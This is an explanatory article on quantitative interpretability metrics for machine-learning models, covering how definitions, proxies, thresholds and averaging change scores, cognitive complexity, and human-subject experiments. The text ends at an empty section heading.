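# Quantitative metrics of model interpretability and how their values depend on definitions

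## What an interpretability score is and which definitions it rests on

An interpretability score is a number, calculated by a formula, that is meant to measure how well people can understand a machine-learning model or an explanation of one. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of default. A model's accuracy is straightforward to score by comparing its outputs with what actually happened. There is no similar record for checking how understandable a model is, so researchers have to decide what "interpretable" should mean and then find something countable that fits that meaning. Two researchers who choose different definitions can give the same model opposite scores.

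Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for interpretability to cases where test accuracy does not capture the real-world consequences of using a model. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Fewer asthmatic patients had died because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low. Accuracy on past patients would not reveal the problem, but someone who could read the model might spot it. Lipton concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that a claim about it means little until its author specifies which one they mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

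### Black boxes, proxy models and recommenders

A black box is a model whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the example of ResNet, an image-classifying neural network with about 50 million learned parameters that performs roughly ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. Even someone with the full list of parameters would have little idea why the network mistook a dog for a wolf.

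A proxy model is a simple model that researchers train to imitate a black-box model so that people can read the proxy instead. LIME, a method by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a proxy around one input. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients indicate which features mattered near that input. The fidelity of a proxy or an explanation is how closely it matches what the black box does, and papers compute it in different ways.

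A local explanation, such as one produced by LIME, accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. A model can be clear in one of these respects and opaque in the other. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the k most similar past cases. A person can justify a single classification by pointing to those similar cases, but can't take in the classifier's behaviour over a large dataset.

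Recommender systems, which pick films, products or courses for a user, show the same contrast. They use a rating matrix, a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a number wherever a user has rated an item. Most cells are empty, and the system predicts the missing ratings. A neighbour method finds the k users whose past ratings are most similar to the given user's and averages their ratings of the item, often giving more weight to the closest matches. If three neighbours gave a film 5, 4 and 4 stars, the plain average is 4.3, and the calculation also serves as an explanation that people with similar taste liked the film.

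Matrix factorisation fills the same cells in another way. It gives each user *u* and each item *i* an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and predicts the rating from the product of the two lists:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \sum_{f} p_{uf}\, q_{if}$$

Here *p* is the user's list of numbers, *q* is the item's, and *f* indexes the positions in both lists. A user with the embedding (1.2, 0.5) and a film with the embedding (3, 1) yield 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.1. Training adjusts all the numbers until the products come close to the known ratings. The numbers have no labels, and one might loosely track a taste for comedy or something no one could name. With either method, the system then ranks the items the user has not yet rated by their predicted ratings and shows the best n, called the top-n list.

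An explanation for a factorised recommendation therefore has to come from elsewhere. Lipton describes a system by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec that learned embeddings together with the topics of product reviews. Each learned number corresponded to a topic, so the system could display that topic's leading words. Another option is to look up the user's neighbours and count a recommendation as explainable if enough of them liked the item, even though the prediction did not use them. Mean Explainability Precision (MEP) uses a rule like this to find the share of each user's recommended items that count as explainable, then averages that share over users.

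### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton distinguished three properties that people conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation needed to produce the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself, as when a node in a decision tree is labeled "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep neural networks.

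A model can have one of these properties without another. A linear model is algorithmically transparent, but to match a deep network's accuracy it often needs heavily engineered inputs that mean nothing to a reader, and so it loses decomposability. Even a part that looks sensible can be unreliable. Lipton notes that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He declined to call any kind of model inherently interpretable, since a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

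Later papers use Lipton's terms with different meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the procedure by which a finished model produces its output, with k-nearest neighbours as the example, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does much the same. Read literally, this newer definition would include a huge neural network with public weights, since every multiplication can be inspected, even though Lipton's definition excludes it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is not true under Lipton's definitions, because a person can work through a tiny neural network by hand without any assurance about how its training would behave on new data.

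Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Interpretability in this sense depends on the audience, and a doctor at a bedside and a scientist with days to spare may need different things from the same model. Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, objects that the definition is circular because it relies on a notion of explanation that nobody has defined. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

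Their more useful contribution is a scheme of three levels at which one can gather evidence:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to alter the output.
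- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity, such as the number of features in a model, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The last level costs little and includes scores computed from a formula alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a proxy appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding. A researcher who reports that a new model is sparser than its rivals is relying on the claim that sparse models are easier to understand, which somebody must have tested.

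Gilpin and colleagues instead distinguish interpretability from completeness. An explanation is interpretable to the extent that people can understand it, and complete to the extent that it describes the system accurately and lets them anticipate its behaviour in more situations. There is a tradeoff between the two. Revealing every parameter and operation of a neural network explains it completely, but no one can understand the result. A reassuring sentence may satisfy readers while having little to do with the system. Gilpin and colleagues cite Bernease Herman's warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions and can push researchers towards persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They recommend judging a method across the whole range of tradeoffs between interpretability and completeness, which a single number cannot capture.

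Porcedda starts from Gilpin and colleagues but reaches a quite different definition. In his scheme, a system is interpretable if one can identify a statistical or functional relation between its inputs and outputs. A white box, meaning a system whose mechanism and operations are accessible, has maximum interpretability by definition, and a black box has zero. ResNet with published parameters would seem to qualify as a white box and so have maximum interpretability. Porcedda accounts for the reader's effort separately, in a quantity he calls understandability.

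### From a definition to a number

Measurement is "the assignment of numbers to objects or events according to rule", a phrase that *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) takes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A rule for scoring interpretability requires five decisions: which property to score, which object to score it in, what countable quantity to use as a stand-in for the property, what threshold to apply, and how to average the results.

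Choosing simulatability as the property to score does not settle what is being scored, because the word has two uses. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through it by hand. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the term to explanations, where it means how well people can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, but its explanations could still score well in the second sense.

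An interpretability score also depends on which measurable quantity stands in for the definition. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. In that study, people answered multiple-choice questions about the output of mathematical formulas, and the measure was the share they answered correctly. An earlier study instead measured how far people's estimates were from the true output of a linear model. A person who calculates 10.1 when the answer is 10 does very well on the second measure but may get no credit on the first if 10.1 is among the options.

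The threshold determines which values of the measured quantity count as interpretable. Lipton's definition contains one in the words "reasonable time". He admits that it is subjective, though he thinks human limits narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Differences within that range still matter, because many models that count as simulatable with a limit of 100 steps per prediction would not with a limit of 10.

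Averaging matters because the effort can vary from one input to the next. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a decision tree. The same tree needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. If a tree reaches an answer after 2 questions for nine inputs out of ten and after 12 for the tenth, its average is 3 and its worst case is 12. Someone who screens routine applications will care about the average, but a lawyer representing the tenth applicant will care about the 12 questions needed for that case.

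### Results of understanding and assumed causes of it

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers measure either its effects or its assumed causes. Lalor and Guo take this distinction from measurement theory. A reflective measure captures an effect of understanding, such as how long people take to simulate a model or how many mistakes they make, so it changes when the model becomes harder to understand. A formative measure captures something that researchers assume causes or prevents understanding. Tree depth is the standard example, since researchers assume that a deeper tree is harder to understand. Lalor and Guo's own cognitive complexity score, which they compute from an algorithm's structure and its readers' prior knowledge, is also formative.

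Formative measures take almost no effort to compute and suggest why one model is easier to understand than another, but they are only as good as the assumption behind them. Slack and colleagues tested one such assumption by collecting both kinds of measure in the same study. They asked 1,000 people to work out by hand the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that returns a probability) and a small neural network, and then to say what each model would return for a slightly altered input. Guessing would have been right half the time. They analysed the responses of the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried seriously.

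| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 of 930 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 of 930 (64%) | 579 of 930 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 of 930 (60%) | 499 of 930 (54%) |

People's scores with the neural network on altered inputs were not distinguishable from guessing. But on the original input, they did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the network, so even the expected ranking of the two models depended on which question people were asked.

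The formative measure was the operation count. As it rose, people took longer on both the original and the altered input, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The other two kinds of model covered narrower ranges of operation counts, and those ranges did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type. The study therefore supports using operation counts reasonably well for comparing trees with each other, but much less for comparing a tree with another kind of model. Speed and accuracy also need not change together. Slack and colleagues cite experiments by Isaac Lage and others, with 900 participants, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down without significantly affecting accuracy.

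Reflective measures can go wrong in their own way, particularly now that researchers use LLMs as cheap substitutes for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which an LLM reads explanations of a text classifier and then predicts the classifier's outputs. The classifier got half the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, LLMs given only a task description and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7, which requires correctly predicting at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The usual fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", but Poché and colleagues found that this can fail too. An "explanation" that only disclosed which name belonged to which label outscored every other concept-based method they tested, though it conveyed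 nothing about how the classifier works.

### Two models that change places

Which is more interpretable, a linear model with 50 coefficients or a full decision tree of depth 12, in which every path from the root to a leaf passes through 12 yes-or-no questions?

To make one prediction, a person multiplies 50 inputs by their coefficients and adds the results for the linear model, or answers 12 questions for the tree. The tree is therefore more interpretable if the score counts steps per prediction. To take in the whole model, the person reads 50 coefficients for the linear model or 2¹² = 4,096 leaves for the tree, so the linear model is far more interpretable if the score counts parts. The ranking reverses because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. Lipton had noticed this and suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes.

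The same disagreement occurs with many other trees. A full tree of depth *d* takes *d* steps per prediction and has 2ᵈ leaves, so the two counts give opposite rankings of the tree and a linear model with 50 coefficients at every depth from 6 to 49. A threshold can favor either model, depending on which count it limits. A limit of 20 steps per prediction admits the tree in the example and rejects the linear model, while a limit of 100 parts does the opposite.

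Jo and colleagues proposed decision complexity to compare different kinds of model. They define it as the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. By that wording, the tree should score about 12, but in their worked examples they count every node of a tree, including both questions and leaves, which gives this one 4,095 + 4,096 = 8,191. A linear model scores its number of features, here 50. The tree therefore ranks first under the definition as worded but last as they apply it. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) has since adopted decision complexity because size counts mean different things in different models.

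Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, reverses the order again. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if a given question about it is easier for a computer to answer. One such question is how to find the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features whose values settle the prediction whatever the other features are. This is easy for a linear model, because weight times value gives each feature's exact contribution to the prediction. For a tree the problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. But they also found that counting the inputs that receive a positive output once some features are fixed is easy for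 trees and hard for linear models.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, then extended the search for sufficient reasons from one prediction to the whole model, looking for the smallest set of features that determines the output for every possible input. This reversed the order of trees and linear models. A tree has a single minimal set, which an algorithm can find quickly, whereas for linear models the problem is coNP-complete and therefore intractable under the same sort of assumption.

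| What one scores | Linear model | Decision tree | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for one prediction | 50 | 12 | Tree |
| Parts in the whole model | 50 | 4,096 leaves | Linear model |
| Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one prediction | Easy | Hard | Linear model |
| Finding the smallest set of features sufficient for all inputs | Hard | Easy | Tree |

Measured by counting, the tree is more interpretable for single outputs and the linear model is more interpretable as a whole. Measuring the difficulty of finding sufficient reasons reverses both rankings. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability, and worst-case computing time is not a close measure of how hard a person finds it to understand a printed model. Still, all four rows are exact results, so someone who favoured either model could cite a sound result to support it.

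### A formula with the definition left out

Some metrics postpone the choice altogether. Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, define IntP, the average interpretability of the explanations that a recommender shows to its users:

$$IntP = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\frac{1}{|E_u|}\sum_{e \in E_u} interpret(e)$$

*U* is the set of users and *E*ᵤ the set of explanations shown to user *u*. The formula averages over each user's explanations and then over users. This choice affects the score. If one user sees one explanation with a value of 1 and another sees nine with a value of 0.5 each, IntP is 0.75, while the plain average over all ten explanations is 0.55. If a user sees no explanations, the formula divides by zero.

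The larger issue is that the paper leaves the definition of interpret(e) open. Felfernig and colleagues suggest estimating it from user feedback, readability heuristics, measures of information complexity or perhaps an LLM's analysis of how understandable the text is. These are different definitions of interpretability, and they can rank the same two recommenders in opposite orders, because user feedback favours explanations that people like while a complexity measure favours short ones. Neither the formula nor a readability heuristic compares an explanation with how the system arrived at its recommendation. A recommender that attached "You may enjoy this" to every item could score close to the maximum on readability, regardless of what it recommended or why.

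## Scores for how hard a model is to follow

The simplest scores for how hard a model is to follow count its parts. For a linear model, researchers usually count the features with a non-zero weight, since the others don't affect the prediction. For a set of if-then rules, they count the rules, and they measure a decision tree by its depth or its number of leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that each leaf corresponds to one rule that a person could extract from the tree, so the number of leaves reflects the size of the whole model, while depth limits how many conditions a person has to check for one prediction.

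A training algorithm can minimise these counts directly, but each one rewards a different way of being small.

| Count | What lowers it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | Using fewer features | How hard each feature is to understand |
| Rules | Having fewer rules | How many conditions each rule contains |
| Tree depth | Shortening the longest path | How many paths there are: a tree of depth 6 can have anywhere from 7 to 64 leaves |
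| Tree leaves | Having fewer paths | How long the paths are: 13 leaves can hang from a single chain of 12 questions |

A model that always returns the same answer gets the best possible value on all four counts. These values are correct, because such a model is easy to follow, but the counts are of little use without a measure of accuracy.

### Moving the difficulty out of the count

A developer can lower a count by moving computation into steps that the count excludes. For example, a developer could replace the 50 features of a linear model with a single feature equal to their weighted sum, using the original weights. The new model makes exactly the same predictions with one non-zero weight instead of 50.

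A decision tree with fewer leaves can take longer to read if its questions are more complex. An ordinary tree compares one feature with one threshold at each node. *Literati* (2026), a method for training trees, allows more complex questions, up to a budget K, where K = 1 gives an ordinary tree. On the Avila dataset, trees with K = 2 needed 25 leaves to match the training accuracy that ordinary trees reached with 35. On the Rice dataset, they needed 20 leaves instead of 40. A tree of yes-or-no questions has one fewer question than it has leaves, so on Avila the reader faces 24 questions instead of 34. If each takes more than about 1.4 times as long to understand as a plain threshold, the tree with fewer leaves takes longer to read.

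The same number can also mean different things in different kinds of model. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) studies policies that can be stated as a sentence made of clauses. A sentence with a given number of clauses always fits into a tree of the same depth, but the reverse is not true. A tree of depth 2 can contain three different questions, one at the root and one on each branch. A tree of depth 4 can contain 15, so trees limited to depth 4 can be far more complicated than sentences limited to four clauses.

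Even decision trees of equal depth can differ a lot in complexity. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers 80 AI models that follow known decision trees, 20 at each depth from one to four. For each model, the researchers searched for the best rule that used a single input field and checked how often it agreed with the full tree on 100 samples. Average agreement fell as depth rose, so depth tracks complexity to some extent, but the researchers concluded that depth alone could not control for it. If the first question in a tree of depth four settles nearly every case, a person who knows only that question can predict most of the tree's outputs. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement measure is also rough, because two trees can be equally close to a single-field rule and still differ in complexity.

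### The cognitive complexity score

None of these counts depends on who is reading. Lalor and Guo designed their cognitive complexity score to apply to any algorithm and to take the reader's knowledge into account. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a control flow graph, a diagram of its instructions and the order in which a computer runs them. A theorem from 1966 guarantees that three structures suffice for any algorithm: one instruction after another, a choice that depends on a condition, and a loop.
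2. List the operations that the reader already knows. Lalor and Guo call these schemas, a term from cognitive load theory, which is a theory of how people learn. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but a procedure they have learned well counts as one thing however complicated it is. Someone who knows how to take an average treats it as a single step, while someone who doesn't has to add and then divide.
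3. Redraw the algorithm as an operation context graph. Each operation the reader knows becomes one node. A condition that restricts which data an operation applies to becomes a "context" around that node. A loop over a complete list disappears, because a person thinks "add them all up" and does not go round the loop item by item.
4. Score each node and add the scores.

The formula for the last step is:

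$$CC(a,u)=\sum_{n} e^{\,C(n)+P(n)+1}$$

Here *a* is the algorithm, *u* is a group of readers who know the same operations, and *n* runs over the nodes of the graph. *C*(*n*) is the number of contexts around a node, and *P*(*n*) is the number of its parents, the earlier operations whose results it uses. The 1 counts the operation itself. The exponent, which Lalor and Guo call the cognitive load of the node, is therefore the number of things the reader has to keep in mind at that step. A higher total means the algorithm is harder to understand.

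The paper's introductory example is calculating the revenue from a list of items, each with a price and a quantity sold. A reader who knows only addition and multiplication needs two steps. The multiplication has a load of 1, and the addition has a load of 2 because it uses the multiplication's result. A reader who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, needs only one step.

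| Task | Reader who knows addition and multiplication | Reader who knows the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | e + e² = 10.1 | e = 2.7 |
| Only items priced above $10 | e² + e³ = 27.5 | e² = 7.4 |
| Only items priced above $10 that sold more than 100 units | e³ + e⁴ = 74.7 | e³ = 20.1 |

Each extra condition adds 1 to every exponent, which multiplies the total by 2.7. This holds whether the condition is as short as "priced above $10" or takes a paragraph to state.

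### Two recommenders on MovieLens 100K

Lalor and Guo then applied the score to two recommender algorithms. The user-item bias method predicts a rating by adding three numbers: the average of all ratings, the item bias (how far the item's ratings are above or below that average, on average) and the user bias (how far the user's ratings are above or below the sum of the other two numbers, on average). If the overall average is 3.5 stars, the item bias for a film is +0.4 and the user bias is −0.2, the predicted rating is 3.7 stars.

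They give its score as 2e⁴ + 3e³ + e, or 172.17. Counting the steps in the method's formulas reproduces that total:

| Step | Contexts | Parents | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all ratings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract that average from each of the item's ratings | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average the differences to get the item bias | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Subtract the overall average and the item bias from each of the user's ratings | 1 | 2 | 4 |
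| Average the differences to get the user bias | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Add the overall average, the item bias and the user bias | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The second algorithm was k-nearest neighbours, which measured how similar two users are by the correlation between their ratings. Calculating a correlation takes many small steps, so the score depends on what the reader knows. A reader with low algorithmic literacy needs 17 operations, while one with high literacy needs only 12 because they can use the dot product and treat the length of a vector as one operation instead of squaring, adding and taking a root. Removing these five steps, each with a load of 3, lowers the score by 5e³, or about 100.

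Exam syllabuses define the two reader groups. Low literacy means knowing the mathematics in a US high school equivalency test, and high literacy means knowing that in a graduate school admission test. Nobody checked whether people who passed these exams treat a dot product as a single step.

To compare complexity with accuracy, Lalor and Guo ran both algorithms on MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings.

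| | User-item bias | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity, low literacy | 172.17 | 359.69 |
| Cognitive complexity, high literacy | 172.17 | 259.27 |
| RMSE, the typical error in stars (lower is better) | 0.872 | 0.791 |
| nDCG, the quality of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| F1, the match between recommended and relevant items (higher is better) | 0.057 | 0.064 |

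They describe the two methods' predictive performance as similar and suggest that managers may prefer user-item bias because it is much easier to interpret. But the accuracy gap is not that small, since the neighbour method's rating errors are 9% lower and its nDCG is 27% higher. A manager would have to weigh that gap against a difference of 188 points of cognitive complexity for low-literacy readers, and no experiment has established how 188 points translates into minutes of study or mistakes.

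### Changing the growth function

Lalor and Guo argue that difficulty grows faster than the number of things a person has to keep in mind, and they allow other non-linear functions in place of the exponential. A reader who has the load of each step can recompute the scores with a different function. The simplest alternative is to add up the loads, but this drops the assumption that difficulty grows faster than the load.

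| Cost of a step with load *L* | User-item bias | Neighbours, low literacy | Neighbours, high literacy | Low-literacy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 18 | 49 | 34 | 2.7 |
| *L*² | 60 | 147 | 102 | 2.5 |
| e^*L* (the published version) | 172.17 | 359.69 | 259.27 | 2.1 |
| 10^*L* | 23,010 | 31,400 | 26,400 | 1.4 |

User-item bias scores as easier every time, and it would under any function that scores heavier steps at least as high as lighter ones. Both algorithms have two steps with a load of 4, but the neighbour method has more steps with loads of 3 and 2, while user-item bias has only one extra step with a load of 1. For low-literacy readers, the neighbour method is 1.4 to 2.7 times as complex, depending on the function. Steeper functions give smaller ratios because the two heaviest steps, which both algorithms share, make up more of each total.

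The ranking of other pairs of algorithms can also depend on the growth function. Under the exponential, one step with a load of 5 scores 148 and ten steps with a load of 2 score 74, so the single step looks harder. Under the plain sum, the single step scores 5 and the ten steps score 20. This matters in practice because Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could set a maximum score, for instance to keep loan decisions understandable to people with a high school education. A lender whose algorithm has a few high-load steps would want a different growth function in the rule from a lender whose algorithm has many low-load steps.

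### Programs, loops and learned weights

The score also depends on how someone writes the algorithm. Suppose a cinema charges adults and children the same price. One program adds the number of adults to the number of children and multiplies by the price, which scores e + e² = 10.1. Another calculates the cost for adults and children separately and adds them, which scores 2e + e³ = 25.5. Both return the same total for every group of visitors. Taking the lowest score over all programs for a function would remove this dependence, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function.

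Loops cause a bigger problem. Lalor and Guo note that 1,000 additional passes through a loop mean more work for a computer but leave the cognitive complexity unchanged. That is reasonable for adding up a list of revenues, but a basic neural network can also be written as a loop. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of learned weights and then replaces negative results with zero, which is two operations for a reader who knows matrix multiplication. Further layers repeat the same loop and add nothing to the score. The score is e + e² ≈ 10.1, or 14.8 if the previous layer's output counts as a parent of the multiplication, whether the network has ten weights or ten billion. Including the training procedure would add more steps, but their number would not depend on the network's size.

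So the learned weights do not affect the score, because they are data that the steps use. Writing each multiplication as a separate line would make the score much larger, but this repeats the problem of the two cinema programs. Lalor and Guo expected the score to show how far apart deep networks and simpler algorithms are. But it measures how hard it is to learn the steps for running a network, while the hard part with a trained network is working out what the weights do. A student can learn the steps in an afternoon without being able to explain any of the network's outputs.

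Lalor and Guo claim four formal properties for the score, and each holds in a narrower sense than its name suggests.

*Universality* means that the method applies to every algorithm and every group of readers. The method meets this standard because every algorithm has a control flow graph, but its score for a neural network can still leave out everything the network has learned.

*Computability* means that a machine can do the scoring. A machine can do this once someone supplies the program and a list of the operations the readers know, but making that list requires evidence about people. Matching the known operations to pieces of a large graph can also be slow, because it is a version of subgraph isomorphism, a problem with no known fast general method.

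*Uniqueness* means that each pairing of an algorithm with a group of readers has exactly one score. The cinema example shows that this applies to a program, not to the function it computes. Even for one program, the proof assumes that readers always use their highest-level operation and that this settles which steps to merge. Suppose a program has four steps in sequence, A, B, C and D, and the reader knows AB, BC and CD as single operations. Merging B with C leaves three nodes and a score of 17.5, while merging A with B and C with D leaves two nodes and a score of 10.1. None of the three operations is at a higher level than the others, so the assumption does not determine which score is right.

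*Monotonicity* means that readers who know more operations never get a higher score. The exponential score can violate this property because merging two steps creates a node that inherits the parents of both. The proof that merging always lowers the score relies only on the reduction in the number of nodes. Consider an invoice program that multiplies price by quantity and then adds shipping and tax, where earlier steps have produced all four numbers. The multiplication has a load of 3 and the addition a load of 4, for a total score of e³ + e⁴ = 74.7. A bookkeeper who knows "invoice total" as one operation has a single node with four parents and a load of 5, for a score of e⁵ = 148.4. This is about twice the score of a reader who needs both steps. Under the plain sum, the score would fall from 7 to 5, so the exponential causes the violation here.

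### Questions for a language model

Another way to automate the scoring is to have an LLM try to follow the model. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) defines an "agent interpretability score" as the share of test questions that an LLM answers correctly when it sees only a text printout of a fitted model. For 43 of the questions, the LLM predicts the output for a given input with up to 20 features. Another 32 are about how the prediction changes when an input changes, and 28 are about the fitted model's structure, such as whether it is compact.

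Scoring a model by how well an LLM answers questions about its printout has an advantage over cognitive complexity because the learned weights matter. A printout that omits them cannot support correct answers about specific predictions. But the score also depends on the LLM, so one with better arithmetic can raise the score of an unchanged model. A sum over 20 features is tedious for a person but easy for a good LLM, so a high score is stronger evidence that software agents can use the model than that people can.

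### Experiments with people

Lalor and Guo did not test their score on readers. In experiments on related measures, people usually took longer to follow larger models, but size predicted their accuracy only in some cases.

The operation count that Slack and colleagues used includes every operation the computer executes, so unlike cognitive complexity, it counts each pass through a loop. Cognitive complexity gives the same score to a neural network with three hidden units and one with three million. The networks that Slack and colleagues tested had just one hidden layer of three units, yet only 36% of people gave the right output for both the original and the altered input, compared with 46% for logistic regression and 64% for decision trees. Guessing would give 25%. Some people needed more than 30 minutes to simulate a network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any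 model that takes more than about 100 operations, though only the neural networks in their study took that many.

#### Which kind of size matters

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the rule-set experiments that Slack and colleagues cite, which varied several kinds of size separately. Participants read handwritten rules about which foods or medicines suited aliens in different conditions. The aliens were imaginary so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants then chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one that the system had made, or said whether changing one condition would alter the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept 367 of the 900. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

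| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer, medicines | Extra time per answer, foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

A rule count increases by the same amount for a new line and a new concept if each takes up one line, but the concept added about five times as much to the time people took. The effects of lines and output terms were also less certain, because they were significant in only one of the two settings after correction for multiple tests.

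Naming a concept did not help either. Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions each time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. This is compatible with Lalor and Guo's theory, because a name saves effort only once the reader has learned the concept thoroughly, and these participants had just met it. But labelling a model's parts is not enough to make the model easier to follow.

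The type of question affected response time more than the length of the rules did. Lengthening the rules from 2 lines to 10 added roughly 8 or 9 seconds, while asking about a changed condition instead of a recommendation added 14 to 21. The study's design may explain why accuracy did not change significantly. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder tasks probably slowed people down rather than causing more errors, and the exclusions had removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

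#### Predicting apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments in this area, with 3,800 participants in total. The experiments varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings, two factors that researchers often assume make a model interpretable. The task was to estimate apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used eight features. The other used two, and calculated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Of the participants given a model, half saw its coefficients and half saw a black box.

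The two versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments in the experiment, so any difference in how people responded to these apartments had to come from how the model looked. The first experiment randomly split 1,250 people into five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. After practising on ten apartments, each person with a model saw twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the actual price.

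People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, by a wide margin. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, worse than people who saw no coefficients. Feature count therefore predicted how well people could simulate a model whose coefficients they saw, but showing the larger model's coefficients seemed to make it harder to simulate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared showing eight coefficients with showing none only after seeing the data, but the result held in their next experiment.

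Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate on average than their own adjusted estimates.

The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000 because it valued each bathroom at $350,000. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who saw a black box, even though the bathroom coefficient gave them the information needed to realise that the price was far too high.

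Three further experiments, each with new participants, looked into this result.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the invented apartment's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
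| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The second experiment is a close replication by the same team. The third and fourth support the team's explanation that a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the apartment. People who had already looked at the apartment, or who got a warning about it, did not have this problem. The harm therefore comes from how and when people see the coefficients, which a fixed property of the model, such as its feature count, can't measure.

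All four experiments used lay people and a single kind of model. The particular features may also have affected the results. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which could look like an error, and people with the two-feature model could see six facts about each apartment that the model did not use.

#### Studies from 2026

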